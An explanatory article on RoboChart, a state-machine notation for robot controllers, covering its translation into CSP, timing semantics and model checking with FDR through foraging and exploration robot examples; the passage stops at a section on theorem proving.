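# RoboChart: a notation for designing and verifying robot control software

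## Describing a robot controller in RoboChart

RoboChart is a graphical language for designing the software that controls robots. An engineer draws the software as a set of diagrams, and an editor, RoboTool, translates them into a mathematical model that another program can search for faults. Six researchers at the University of York created the language: Alvaro Miyazawa, Pedro Ribeiro, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock in computer science, and Wei Li and Jon Timmis in electronic engineering. The fullest account is *RoboChart* (Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), a 53-page article in *Software and Systems Modeling*.

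Roboticists often plan a controller as a state machine, a drawing in which boxes stand for the situations a robot can be in and arrows for the moves between them. These drawings often lack a precise syntax, let alone a precise meaning. They cover only the control software, and timing is described in the accompanying text. A programmer then writes a simulation using the drawing as a rough guide, and later patches the code by hand so that it works on a real robot in a real environment. As Ana Cavalcanti observes, the simulation code is then the only full account of the system. If the code and the drawing disagree, an engineer has no firm basis for calling either one wrong.

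The York group, now called RoboStar, began its work under a research agenda called RoboCalc. In *RoboChart Reference Manual*, Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2016) gave the first full version of the language, though it did not yet have rules for connections, statements or types. They wanted a modelling language with an exact meaning, simulations that a tool could generate from it, and mathematical verification. In 2017, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues presented the language to a robotics conference in *Automatic Property Checking of Robotic Applications*. Li, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017) used it to generate C++ code for simulated robot swarms in *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers*. The 2019 article brought together the notation, its rules and its mathematical definition.

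### The ideas behind the notation

RoboChart bases its diagrams on UML (Unified Modeling Language), a widely used family of software drawings. Its mathematics comes from CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language for describing systems that interact. An event in CSP is an indivisible interaction that takes no time, such as a gripper closing on an object. A process describes which events can happen and in what order. The process for a simple gripper might allow a grasp, then a release, then another grasp, but never two grasps in a row.

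A process is nondeterministic when it leaves open which of several behaviours comes next. For example, a specification might let a robot either look for another object or recharge after it delivers one. A design that always looks for another object meets that specification. In CSP, the design is said to refine the specification, because the specification allows every behaviour of the design. A process is in deadlock when it can do nothing further, as when two programs each wait for the other to signal first.

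Model checking tests whether a model has a given property, such as freedom from deadlock, by exploring every state the model can reach. RoboChart uses a tool named FDR for this. If the property fails, FDR reports a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Miyazawa and colleagues contrast this with simulation, which can show how a robot behaves in particular scenarios but cannot cover all of them.

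### A foraging robot, piece by piece

The running example in the 2019 article is a robot in a swarm. Each robot searches one area, the source, for objects. It picks one up and carries it towards another area, the nest, but need not go the whole way. After a distance P, the partition length, it stops and waits for another robot to take the object further. Shorter trips help because a robot's estimate of its own position gets worse the farther it travels. When a robot returns to the source, it increases P if it finds an object and reduces P if it doesn't.

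The designers of this behaviour had already published a state machine for it, but their diagram did not show which state the robot starts in, how long it waits for a partner before giving up, or when it abandons its search around the source. Miyazawa and colleagues had to go back to the English description to build a precise model.

That model includes a robotic platform, an abstract description of the hardware that lists only what the software can use. The foraging platform has a variable, *dist*, for the distance travelled, and a constant, *nest*, for the nest's position. It also has seven operations, which are actions the software can make the robot perform. *Grasp*, *Store* and *Transfer* handle objects, while *move*, *Explore*, *ExploreNeighbourhood* and *GoTo* control movement. The platform's four events are *obstacle*, *collected*, *stored* and *transferred*. The last three signal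 that a grasp, a delivery and a handover, respectively, have succeeded.

A designer can often choose between variables, operations and events to describe the same hardware, and the choice determines how much the design assumes. Two variables for the speeds of the left and right wheels suggest a robot with wheels. An operation *move*, which takes a forward speed and a turning speed, assumes only that the robot can go forward and turn. Events hide the most detail. For example, the event *obstacle* occurs when there is an obstacle, but the model doesn't include the sensor readings behind it, so checking the model can't find bugs in the code that interprets those readings.

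A state machine describes the controller's behaviour. It can contain states, where the machine may rest, and junctions, which it must leave immediately. A state can have an entry action that runs on arrival, a during action that runs while the machine stays there, and an exit action that runs on departure. A transition can have a trigger (an event that must occur), a guard (a condition in square brackets that must be true) and an action. When the machine takes a transition, it runs the exit action of the old state, then the transition's action, then the entry action of the new state. Li and colleagues explain that a transition with a guard and no trigger fires as soon as the guard holds.

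The foraging machine has six states, and its initial junction leads to *Exploring*.

| State | What the robot does | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring* | Searches for an object | *collected*: to *GoToNest* |
| *GoToNest* | Sets *dist* to zero, then heads for the nest | *stored*: to *GoToSource*; [*dist* > P]: to *WaitForTransfer* |
| *WaitForTransfer* | Stops and waits for another robot | *transferred*: to *GoToSource*; waited too long: to *GoToNestDirectly* |
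| *GoToNestDirectly* | Carries the object to the nest itself | Object stored: to *GoToSource* |
| *GoToSource* | Heads for where it believes the objects are | Close enough: to *Neighbourhood* |
| *Neighbourhood* | Searches around that spot | *collected*: increases P, to *GoToNest*; searched too long: reduces P, to *Exploring* |

Two constants, *waitDeadline* and *explorationDeadline*, set the time limits that readers could not find in the original diagram, and a clock in the machine measures time against them. The model can leave other details unspecified. For example, it gives no formulas for the functions that increase and reduce P, and requires only that the input be positive and the result change in a consistent direction. The original designers had tried two formulas in simulation, and these conditions capture the properties of both.

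Writing the machine out in this detail exposed a problem in *GoToNest*. Suppose the robot exceeds the distance P just as it reaches the nest and puts its object down. The event *stored* occurs while *dist* > P is true, so both transitions are possible, and the model doesn't specify which one the robot takes. Going to *GoToSource* is correct, but if the robot goes to *WaitForTransfer*, it waits at the nest to hand over an object it no longer has. The published diagram contains the same ambiguity, but it is hard to spot there, and Miyazawa and colleagues found it only when they analysed their RoboChart version.

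They left the nondeterminism in the model. RoboChart allows it, and a property that holds of the machine holds whichever transition a later, more concrete design picks. They expect that a simulation or a deployed robot would have to choose one transition. I would add that a designer has to decide whether waiting at the nest empty-handed is acceptable for foraging.

The foraging machine also needs the robot's position, which the platform does not provide as a variable. A separate machine, *PositionEstimation*, calculates the position and writes it to a variable that both machines share. A controller, *ForagingC*, contains the two machines and passes events from the platform to the foraging machine. A controller often corresponds to one processor on the robot. In the chemical-detecting robot that Miyazawa and colleagues model, one controller represents the main computer, which detects gas and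 steers, and another represents a small microcontroller that runs the light, the siren and the flag. Machines within one controller do not imply separate processors, and a programmer may well implement them as a single thread.

The outermost element is the module, which joins one platform to one or more controllers. The foraging module contains the platform and two controllers, *ForagingC* and one for avoiding obstacles. The controllers interact only with the platform, not with each other.

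### The rules and their price

RoboTool lets an engineer save a half-finished drawing, so the language needs rules that separate complete, meaningful models from the rest. *RoboChart Reference Manual* (Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2019) lists these well-formedness rules in full. Many are simple. Every state machine must have exactly one initial junction, a rule that the published foraging diagram would have broken. Connections may join only events of the same type. The platform must provide every variable and operation that the module's controllers require from outside, and one controller cannot use an operation from another.

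Other rules forbid some things that UML allows to make the model compositional, so that the meaning of a whole diagram follows from the meanings of its parts. An engineer can then replace one state or machine with a refined version and know that the whole remains a refinement of the original.

RoboChart forbids transitions between levels of nesting. A state can contain a smaller machine of its own, and in UML a transition may run from a state inside it straight to a state outside. Such a transition interrupts the enclosing states as well as the one it starts from, so a reader cannot work out what a state does from its contents alone. The 2016 manual shows a workaround for a robot that looks for a chemical source and marks it with a flag. The state *Detect* contains the states *Searching* and *Approach*, and once the robot reaches the source, the machine should move to *Flag*, which lies outside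 *Detect*. In UML, a single transition from *Approach* to *Flag* would be enough. In Miyazawa and colleagues' version, a transition from *Approach* to a final state inside *Detect* sets a variable *reached* to true, and a separate transition from *Detect* to *Flag* has *reached* as its guard. This requires an extra variable, state and transition.

UML also lets several states of one machine be active in parallel. Miyazawa and colleagues left this out partly because it complicates the mathematics, and partly because they could not tell from published robot designs how parallel states should interact. A RoboChart modeller uses separate machines instead, as with *PositionEstimation*. This works well for an activity that runs all the time, but one that should run only while another machine is in a certain state needs extra events or shared variables to start and stop it.

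RoboChart also omits history junctions, which let a UML machine return to the inner state it last occupied. A modeller who wants that behaviour has to store the last state in a variable and branch on it.

Some evidence suggests that RoboChart's restrictions are worthwhile. Members of the same team had earlier given CSP-based meanings to much larger subsets of UML and of Stateflow, a commercial state-machine tool, but those models needed further transformation before even simple checks would run. RoboChart models can go directly to the checker. It is less clear how much the restrictions bother working engineers, since the team had no usability studies of RoboTool to report in 2019.

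In the 2016 RoboChart manual, communication with the hardware platform was synchronous, meaning that both sides had to take part at the same moment. By 2019 it was always asynchronous, so the software sends its signal and carries on. The rule changed because real sensors and actuators can ignore a signal but cannot stop the software from sending it, so a model in which the hardware blocks the software would be unrealistic. With asynchronous communication, the software cannot tell from sending a signal whether the hardware has acted on it. A designer who needs to know must include an event for the reply, much as *stored* reports the end of a delivery.

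Junctions have the strictest rules because a machine cannot wait in one. Transitions out of a junction cannot have triggers, since the event might never occur; a designer who wants the machine to wait for something must use a state. The guards must also form a cover, meaning that at least one is true in every possible case. Suppose a junction has two transitions out, with guards x > 0 and x < 0. If x = 0, both guards are false and the machine can neither leave nor stay, so it deadlocks. Changing the first guard to x ≥ 0 fixes this. Changing both, to x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, also satisfies the rule, but the model is then nondeterministic at x = 0 because both transitions are available.

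This mistake is easy to make, and the editor does not catch it. Deciding whether a set of guards covers every case can require a theorem prover, and *RoboTool RoboChart Tool Manual* (Baxter, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2025) still lists the rule as one of two that RoboTool does not implement. An engineer who draws the junction with the gap at zero gets no error message. RoboTool generates the mathematical model anyway, and a deadlock check on that model can find the fault.

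## Translating the model into CSP, including its timing

RoboTool builds the mathematical model by applying fixed translation rules to the diagram. Each rule translates one kind of RoboChart element into a CSP process, and the tool's code follows the published rules closely. RoboTool produces an untimed version of the model, which records only which events can happen and in what order, and a timed version, which adds clocks, waits and deadlines. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) confirms that RoboChart still has both versions. A check applies to both unless the engineer selects one.

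### Processes and memories

The translation turns modules, controllers, state machines and states into processes. It joins them mainly by parallel composition, a CSP operator that runs processes side by side and makes them perform chosen events together. The process for the foraging module combines the processes for its two controllers, and the process for *ForagingC* combines those for its two machines. The foraging machine's process combines one process for each of its six states with a small process that enters *Exploring* at the start. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) describes the same structure for a chemical-detecting robot.

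Two other operators, renaming and hiding, connect the parts. Renaming gives two events the same name, so a line in the diagram between the platform's *transferred* and the controller's *transferred* becomes a single event in CSP. Hiding makes an event internal, which means it still happens but nothing outside the process can observe or prevent it. The finished module leaves visible only the platform's events, assignments to its variables, and calls to and returns from its operations.

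If two controllers communicate asynchronously, the translation puts a buffer between them that holds one value. The buffer always accepts a new value, which replaces the old one even if the receiver hasn't collected it.

CSP processes do not share variables, so the translation adds memory processes to hold them, one for the platform and one for each controller and machine. When the foraging robot enters *GoToNest*, for example, it sets *dist* to zero. An event carries the zero to the platform's memory, which passes it to the memory of *ForagingC*. That memory then passes it to the memories of both machines, one after the other. Each machine reads its own copy, so its process stays the same whether the variable belongs to the platform or to the controller.

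A machine's memory also evaluates the guards on its transitions. The foraging machine's memory includes this line for the transition from *GoToNest* to *WaitForTransfer*:

```
(dist > P) & internal.t2 -> ...
```

The event after the `&` is available only while the condition before it is true. The name `t2` identifies the transition, and `internal` takes the place of a trigger, because this transition has none.

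### One transition, event by event

The process for *GoToNest* contains the rest of the transition:

```
internal.t2           -- take the transition
-> exit.GTN.GTN       -- start leaving the old state
-> exited.GTN.GTN     -- finish leaving it
-> enter.GTN.WFT      -- start entering the new state
-> entered.GTN.WFT    -- finish entering it
-> GoToNest           -- go back to the beginning
```

Each arrow means "and then", and text after `--` is a comment. GTN and WFT stand for *GoToNest* and *WaitForTransfer*. In each event, the first name is the state that makes the request and the second is the state that should exit or enter.

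Suppose P is 10 and *dist* rises to 11. The guard is now true, so the memory allows `internal.t2`. The state's process and the memory perform this event together, which interrupts the robot's movement towards the nest. The event `exit.GTN.GTN` then marks the start of the exit. Next, a state would exit any active inner state and then run its own exit action, but *GoToNest* has neither, so `exited.GTN.GTN` follows directly. If the transition had an action, it would run next.

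The event `enter.GTN.WFT` starts the process for *WaitForTransfer*, which has been idle until now. Once any entry action has finished, `entered.GTN.WFT` marks the end of the entry. The transitions out of *WaitForTransfer* become available only after this event. The process for *GoToNest* returns to its beginning so that the robot can enter that state again.

The translation also shows the source of the ambiguity at the nest. While *dist* > P, the process for *GoToNest* offers a choice between *stored* and `internal.t2`. The translation hides `internal.t2`, so the platform cannot block it, and either event can happen first even when the platform is about to signal *stored*.

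### Why the parts can be replaced

A state's process has to work wherever a designer places the state. This is difficult because leaving an outer state also ends any state active inside it. The inner state's process must therefore respond to transitions outside the state, but its definition should not depend on where the state is placed.

Miyazawa and colleagues solve this by making each state's process accept its own transitions and any that a surrounding state could have, which is far more than the diagram contains. When the translation places the state inside a parent, it blocks the transitions that cannot apply there, such as those that start from a neighbouring state.

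The state's process can ignore only the transitions between its own inner states, because they never cause the state itself to exit. RoboChart bans transitions between levels to keep the translation compositional. If a transition could run from an inner state directly to the outside, the outer state's process would need to include it, and changing the inner state could then change the translation of every state around it.

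CSP's operators preserve refinement, so if a machine S' refines a machine S, a controller containing S' refines the same controller containing S, and likewise for the module. Suppose, for example, that the first version of *PositionEstimation* may write any of several estimates, and a later version always writes one particular estimate from among them. An engineer who shows that the new machine refines the old one does not have to compare the two complete modules. The new module cannot perform any sequence of events that the original could not.

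This guarantee covers only visible behaviour. The translation hides `enter`, `exit` and their counterparts in the complete model, so a refined machine may have more or fewer states than the original. For example, a property about the time spent in *Neighbourhood* might not hold in the refined machine.

### Budgets and deadlines

In the 2016 manual, Miyazawa and colleagues assumed that operations take no time and that transitions happen as soon as they can, so designers had to state where time passes. *Modelling and Verification of Timed Robotic Controllers* (Ribeiro, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2017) gave a mathematical meaning to the constructs used to state this. By 2019 the rule for operations had changed so that an operation without a definition may take any amount of time and need not finish.

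| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `#C` | Reset clock C |
| `since(C)` | The time since the last reset of C |
| `sinceEntry(S)` | The time since the machine entered state S |
| `Wait(d)` | Let exactly d time units pass |
| `Wait([a,b])` | Let between a and b time units pass, with the exact number left open |
| `A <{d}` | Action A must finish within d time units |
| `e <{d}` | The trigger event e must happen within d time units |

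The two forms of `Wait` are budgets, which allow time to pass. A deadline sets a time limit for an action or event. Ribeiro and colleagues use both in a model of a robot that drives in a square. On meeting an obstacle, the robot performs `avoid(); wait(2)`, which allows two time units to get around it. The command to drive forward, `moveForward(linear) <{0}`, must finish without any time passing. They consider this reasonable because such a command usually just assigns a value to a variable.

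The budget does not limit how long avoidance takes. If `avoid` takes three units, the whole sequence lasts five. A designer who wants avoidance to finish within two units needs a deadline.

The same robot also uses a clock, C, which it resets at the start of each side of the square. It turns when `since(C)==5` and starts avoiding an obstacle only if `since(C)<3`, so the two time units set aside for avoidance end before the turn.

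In RoboChart, `since` and `sinceEntry` may appear only in guards, and a guard can compare each only with a constant, not with another clock. A machine cannot use them to refer to another machine's clocks or states, so two machines that need to coordinate their timing must exchange events.

### Counting time with tock

RoboTool writes the timed version in tock-CSP, a form of CSP in which the event `tock` marks the passing of one time unit. All the processes perform `tock` together, so they share a single clock. FDR can insert most of these events automatically, as the University of Oxford's *FDR Manual* (2020) explains. With the setting that RoboTool uses, in which ordinary events take no time, FDR turns the first of these lines into the second:

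```
P = a -> P
P = a -> P [] tock -> P
```

The symbol `[]` is a choice, so P can now wait any number of time units for *a*. FDR also changes `STOP`, the process that does nothing, into one that performs `tock` forever.

Clocks need extra processes. Take the guard `since(T) > waitDeadline`, which makes the foraging robot give up waiting for a partner, and let *waitDeadline* be 3. The translation does not store the value of T. It stores whether the guard's condition is true, as a Boolean (a true-or-false value) in the machine's memory, and adds a process to update it. In outline:

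```
Monitor = after 4 tocks, set the Boolean to true;
          if a reset of T happens at any point, go to Reset
Reset   = set the Boolean to false, then go to Monitor
```

After a reset, the Boolean stays false for the first three tocks, since 3 is not greater than 3. It turns true after the fourth and stays true until the next reset, when it becomes false and the count starts again. With `>=` instead of `>`, it would turn true after the third tock. Once the Boolean is true, the process no longer needs to count, whereas a stored clock value could keep growing for as long as the robot waited.

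The update process also blocks the guarded transition briefly while the Boolean is changing, so that the machine cannot take the transition using the old value.

A deadline limits how many tocks can occur before an action finishes. For `A <{2}`, the translation runs action A in parallel with a process that permits two tocks and then refuses any more. If A finishes in time, a hidden event ends the second process, and time can continue. If A is `Wait(3)`, it needs a third tock to finish, but the deadline process refuses it. Neither can proceed, and since every process in the model shares `tock`, time stops for all of them, which is called a timelock.

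Time does not stop for a real robot, so a timelock in the model means that the model's requirements can conflict and the robot may miss a deadline. A timelock differs from an ordinary deadlock, since a robot that sits still forever while its clock ticks has no timelock.

Some deadlines are implicit. In Miyazawa and colleagues' model of an autonomous chemical detector, the robot calls an operation, *randomWalk*, on entering its *Waiting* state. The call must start immediately, and the model treats the operation as taking no time. The machine can therefore reach a timelock before the call, if the platform doesn't accept it at once, or after it, if the operation doesn't return at once. Both timelocks disappear only if the designer assumes that the platform always accepts the call and that the operation finishes instantly, which may not be true of a real platform.

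Deadlines on triggers apply only while the machine is in the relevant state and the transition's guard is true. The same detector has a transition with the trigger `odometer?d1 <{0}`, which requires a distance reading as soon as the robot enters the state *AssessPosition*. In general, a machine can satisfy a trigger deadline without the event happening if the guard becomes false in time or the machine leaves the state by another transition.

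### Maximal progress and whole time units

The timed model follows maximal progress, the principle that hidden steps happen before time can advance. Without this rule, the hidden event that sets the Boolean to true could be delayed well past the fourth tock, and the robot might wait much longer than its guard allows. Hiding an event in FDR does not enforce maximal progress, so RoboTool adds an instruction that permits `tock` only when no hidden step is available.

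With maximal progress, the foraging robot cannot stay in *WaitForTransfer* after the guard for leaving becomes true, so with *waitDeadline* at 3 it leaves before the fifth tock. The rule also reduces the ambiguity at the nest. Once *dist* exceeds P, the robot must leave *GoToNest* before the next tock, so it can make the wrong choice only if *stored* occurs within that same time unit, a limit that the untimed version lacks.

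The model measures time only in whole units. Between two tocks, it records the order of events but not how far apart they are. If a unit is one second, two events with a single tock between them could be anywhere from a few milliseconds to almost two seconds apart.

Rounding also affects guards. Suppose the robot should give up just after three seconds. With one-second units, the guard `since(T)>3` becomes true at four seconds. With units of a tenth of a second, the guard would be `since(T)>30`, which becomes true at 3.1 seconds. The model then needs ten times as many tocks to cover the same period, so checking it can take more computation.

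### Why CSP instead of timed automata

Timed automata, another common way to model systems with deadlines, are state machines with continuously running clocks. Conditions on the clocks determine when an automaton may or must change state. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, checks them against properties written in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the light eventually turns off". Some of RoboChart's timing constructs come from timed automata, and Miyazawa and colleagues acknowledge that they could have translated RoboChart into timed automata too.

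RoboChart's designers chose CSP largely because it supports refinement. They also wanted to use FDR to test the translation early. In the longer term, they planned to connect CSP to Unifying Theories of Programming, a broader mathematical framework that supports theorem proving and could accommodate probability and continuous motion. They were also concerned about UPPAAL's support for variables, and expected comparable UPPAAL models to need additional states and automata.

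Abba, Cavalcanti and Jacob (2021), in *Temporal Reasoning Through Automatic Translation of tock-CSP into Timed Automata*, add that timed automata lack CSP's compositional structure. They also explain why tock-CSP was chosen over Timed CSP, an older extension that measures time in real numbers. Timed CSP cannot express deadlines, and no tool could check its models directly.

Timed automata use continuous clocks, which avoid the rounding described above. They can also be checked against temporal logic formulas, which can express properties that ordinary refinement checks cannot. Abba and colleagues give the example of an automatic door that opens, closes after at least one time unit, and then switches off a light. In UPPAAL, one short line is enough to specify that the light eventually goes off, which tock-CSP has no direct way to check.

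Requirements that something happen "eventually" are difficult to check. A refinement check can handle a requirement that a robot deliver its object within 100 time units, because a finite sequence of events can show a failure. No finite sequence can show that the robot will never deliver it, since the delivery might still come later. Abba and colleagues cite a result by Gavin Lowe that such properties require a more detailed form of refinement, called refusal testing. An older version of FDR supported refusal testing, but the University of Oxford lists it among the features missing from FDR4.

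Abba and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that translates tock-CSP into networks of small timed automata. They compared finite sequences of events before and after translation for 111 small processes that combined the language's constructs in pairs, and also tried five larger examples, none of which was a robot. The largest, a railway crossing, had 80 states and 361 transitions. The tool lets users check tock-CSP models against UPPAAL's "eventually" properties, but it keeps `tock` as an event that occurs once per time unit, so the translated models still count time in whole units.

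## Checking the model with FDR and reading the result

Each time an engineer saves a valid model, RoboTool writes a CSP version of it to files that FDR can open. The engineer then chooses the values for the model to use and the properties for FDR to test. If a property fails, the engineer works out the cause from FDR's counterexample, corrects the model or the property, and runs the check again.

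### Choosing values

FDR needs a finite set of values for every type and a definition for every constant and function. RoboChart models often leave these unspecified. The foraging model, for example, gives no values for its two time limits and no formulas for changing P. An instantiation supplies the missing values and definitions, and RoboTool puts defaults in `instantiations.csp`. These defaults replace an infinite type, such as the integers, with two or three values, typically 0, 1 and 2. A natural-number constant becomes 0, and a function without a formula returns the same default value for every input.

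These defaults let FDR run, but they may make little sense for the robot. The foraging machine uses a function *d*, which gives the distance between two points, to decide whether it is close enough to the source. Under the default, *d* returns the same value for every pair of points, so the robot is either always close enough or never close enough. Miyazawa and colleagues therefore supplied their own definition of *d*, along with new values for the natural numbers and for one of the machine's constants.

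An engineer can edit the file or set constants for a single check. RoboTool regenerates the file's definitions on every save, so Baxter and colleagues tell users to add `not` to the comment above any definition they want to keep.

### The standard checks

RoboTool also generates checks that make sense for almost any robot. In 2019 it covered these properties:

| Property | What a failure means | Version of the model |
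|---|---|---|
| Deadlock freedom | The model can reach a point where nothing further can happen | Untimed |
| Divergence freedom | The model can take hidden steps forever, with no visible event | Both |
| Determinism | After the same events, the model may either accept or refuse the next one | Both |
| Termination | The model may never finish | Both |
| Timelock freedom | A deadline can stop time | Timed |
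| State reachability | The machine can never enter the state | Timed |
| Clock initialisation | A guard may use a clock before the machine has reset it | Timed |

Some failures are harmless. The foraging robot is supposed to run indefinitely, so its machine fails the termination check. To get a report without such false alarms, the engineer lists the expected results in a separate file, using a restricted form of English:

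```
assertion A1: Foraging is deadlock-free
assertion A2: DTP does not terminate
timed assertion A3: Foraging is timelock-free
timed assertion A4: DTP is divergence-free
    with constant waitDeadline of DTP set to 2
```

*DTP* is the name of the foraging machine. RoboTool passes the assertions to FDR and displays a table of results.

To find out whether the robot can enter *Neighbourhood*, RoboTool hides every event except entries to that state, then uses FDR to check that the resulting process does nothing. The engineer hopes this check fails, because the counterexample is a route to the state.

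For other properties, a counterexample indicates a problem, but RoboTool's report lists only which assertions failed. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, explain that the engineer must open FDR to see the sequence of events behind a failure. These events match the events, variables and operations in the diagram, but the engineer still has to trace them through the diagram by hand.

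When the restricted English cannot express a requirement, the engineer writes a CSP specification for it in the same file. Miyazawa and colleagues, for instance, defined a version of the foraging machine in which the event *obstacle* never occurs and checked that it was still free of deadlock. The machine therefore doesn't need to meet an obstacle to keep going.

The engineer can also choose how strictly FDR compares a model with its specification. In the traces model, FDR compares only sequences of events, so a robot that never does anything satisfies every specification. In the failures model, FDR also checks which events the robot can refuse, and in the failures-divergences model, it also checks whether the robot can perform hidden events forever.

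### Four requirements for an exploration robot

Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Formal design, verification and implementation of robotic controller software*, took one robot through the whole procedure. It explores an area while avoiding obstacles, heads for a charging station when its battery runs low, and stops if an operator sends a command. They set four requirements:

- **R1:** If the robot detects a command, it stops.
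- **R2:** When it finds the charging station, it flashes its lights and stops, and can still accept a command.
- **R3:** When it detects an obstacle and there is no command, it changes direction or reverses.
- **R4:** After detecting an obstacle, it reads its odometer, which measures the distance travelled, immediately.

In the notation that FDR reads, R1 looks roughly like this:

```
R1 = CHAOS(Events) [| {|cmd|} |> (StopOp ; STOP)
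```

`CHAOS(Events)` is the most permissive process, which may perform or refuse any event at any time. The operator `[| {|cmd|} |>` ends this process as soon as the event *cmd*, the command from the robot's operator, occurs. The robot must then call `StopOp`, the operation that stops it, and do nothing more (`STOP`), although time can still pass.

FDR checked R1 ⊑ *System*, where *System* is the CSP process for the whole module, and confirmed that *System* refines R1. After a command, the model therefore always calls the stop operation and does nothing else. The specification requires the software to finish this call at once, but it does not limit how long the wheels take to stop turning.

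R1 also doesn't guarantee that the robot will accept a command. `CHAOS(Events)` may refuse *cmd*, so a model that never accepted a command would satisfy R1. To rule this out, an engineer would need a specification that offers *cmd* throughout the search. R2 guarantees that the model accepts *cmd* in one situation, after the robot has found the charging station, flashed its lights and stopped. The specification cannot refuse *cmd* at that point, so the model must accept it.

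### Two failures and their repair

All four requirements hold for the final model, but R3 and R4 failed for an earlier version. In that version, the two states for avoiding obstacles, *Avoiding* and *AvoidingAgain*, each contained a smaller state called *Watch*. A transition from *Watch* back to itself read the robot's odometer.

The model did not limit how often the robot could take this transition, and FDR found that the robot could request readings forever without reversing or even accepting a command. No real robot can take infinitely many readings in a finite time, but the model did not include that assumption. Li and colleagues first tried limiting the number of readings in the check itself. R1 would not have exposed this problem, because `CHAOS(Events)` can also perform *odometer* forever while refusing *cmd*.

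The counterexample for R4 pointed to a fault in the design. In outline, it was:

```
call MoveForward  ->  obstacle  ->  call ChangeDirection
```

The robot had started turning before it read the odometer. The order matters because the robot uses two readings, d0 and d1, to tell whether it is stuck. If d1 − d0 is greater than a constant, *stuckDist*, it has made progress and goes back to *Avoiding*. Otherwise, it reverses. Li and colleagues followed the counterexample through the diagram and realised that the robot could leave *AvoidingAgain* with d1 out of date or never set. It might then reverse when it was not stuck, or fail to reverse when it was.

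They changed the model so that the robot reads the odometer on entering each of the two states. FDR then showed that the reading could still be delayed, which R4 forbids, so they gave the reading a deadline of zero. The final model satisfies R4, but the result applies only to a robot whose odometer responds at once.

Each property took a couple of seconds to check on a desktop computer with an Intel i3 processor. An engineer could therefore run all four after every change to a model of this size.

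### From the model to two real robots

Li and colleagues then used RoboTool to generate C++ code from the model, and added code by hand for each robot's sensors and motors. They ran the code in ARGoS, a robot simulator, in a square arena 1.5 metres wide with randomly placed obstacles and a light for the charging station. In one run, the robot met an obstacle at time step 10 and began to turn. It was still turning when it received a command at step 20, and it stopped immediately. In another run, the robot avoided several obstacles and stopped at the light. The simulations tested R1 to R3, but not R4.

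The same code ran on an e-puck, a wheeled robot about seven centimetres across, and on a hexaberry, a robot that the York Robot Lab built around a Raspberry Pi computer. The article shows three runs in simulation and plots the speeds from two runs on each physical robot.

Li and colleagues consider the simulated runs adequate because the controller is deterministic, so other runs would follow similar sequences. This holds only if the controller receives similar inputs, and the physical robots' sensor readings were sometimes wrong. An infrared beacon interfered with their proximity sensors, so they swerved to avoid obstacles that weren't there. Li and colleagues reduced the noise by synchronising the beacon with the robots' control cycle. They also had to set a different turning time for the simulation and for each robot. FDR could not have found either problem because the model doesn't include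 sensor noise or the speed of a real turn.

These runs can show that the generated code works on real hardware, but there are too few to show how often it would fail. Li and colleagues also recorded the states and events in each run and used FDR to check that the model allowed the recorded sequence. This check can reveal mistakes in the code generator, but only ones that affect the recorded runs. The generator handled only one controller with one state machine, so it could not yet produce code for the complete foraging model.

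### How large the models become

In 2019, Miyazawa and colleagues measured FDR's performance on a remote-controlled chemical detector, an autonomous version of it, and the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by making robots with too few neighbours turn back. They added a fourth example, a transporter, for the timed version.

| Model | States, untimed | States, timed | Time to compile, untimed | Time to compile, timed | Longest check, timed |
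|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical detector | 70 | 504 | 0.07 s | 0.10 s | 0.26 s |
| Alpha algorithm | 15 | 4,427 | 0.16 s | 4.36 s | 0.48 s |
| Autonomous detector | 47 | 83 | 0.50 s | 1.87 s | 0.07 s |
| Transporter | – | 78 | – | 15.65 s | 0.09 s |

Before searching, FDR compiles the model into a graph of states and transitions. For the transporter, compiling took more than 15 seconds, while the longest search took less than a tenth of a second. A small number of states therefore doesn't guarantee a quick result.

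The two columns of states are not directly comparable. The untimed figures count states after compression, in which FDR replaces parts of the graph with smaller equivalents. Miyazawa and colleagues describe the timed figures as states "visited". They attribute the increase mainly to `tock`, but some of it may come from the different way of counting. The autonomous detector even has fewer transitions in the timed version (611) than in the untimed one (702).

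Miyazawa and colleagues report that the graphs are often large without compression, but that their size after compression is roughly proportional to the number of states in the diagram. They based this on a few examples and called for further evaluation.

The range of values chosen for each variable also affects the size of the state space. Four variables that can each be 0, 1 or 2 have 3⁴ = 81 combinations of values. If each can take 100 values, there are 100 million combinations, and the machine might be in any of its states with each one. This rapid growth is known as state explosion. Li and colleagues find that it affects high-level designs less because they leave out much of the detail.

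### What a small range of numbers can hide

Small ranges keep the checks fast, but a pass applies only to the values FDR used. Suppose an engineer checks the exploration robot with odometer readings of 0, 1 and 2, and sets *stuckDist* to 2. The difference d1 − d0 can never exceed 2, so the robot always counts as stuck. FDR never explores the transition from *AvoidingAgain* back to *Avoiding*, and misses any fault that depends on it. A reachability check would not reveal this gap, because the robot can also enter *Avoiding* from *Exploring*.

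RoboTool also adapts arithmetic to keep results within the chosen range. With a maximum of 2, for example, 2 + 1 cannot give 3. A counterexample may come from this restricted arithmetic rather than the design, so an engineer should confirm that it makes sense with realistic numbers.

Time limits need values too. In a RoboTool manual example, Baxter and colleagues check a machine with six time and distance settings all equal to 1. If a machine passes with a time limit of 1, that does not show that it would pass with a limit of 30. The engineer can repeat the check with other values, and should at least include some that make each guard true and some that make it false, but repeated checks cannot cover every value of an infinite type.

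### Proving a property for all values

A theorem prover can cover infinitely many values because it reasons about them with logic instead of trying them one at a time. In *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018) used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a RoboChart machine is free of deadlock.

The example, *GasAnalysis*, is part of the chemical detector. It receives sensor readings and decides whether they indicate gas. If they do, it compares the intensity with a threshold, then either stops the robot or turns it towards the source. The list of readings can be any length, and the model does not define the function that calculates intensity.

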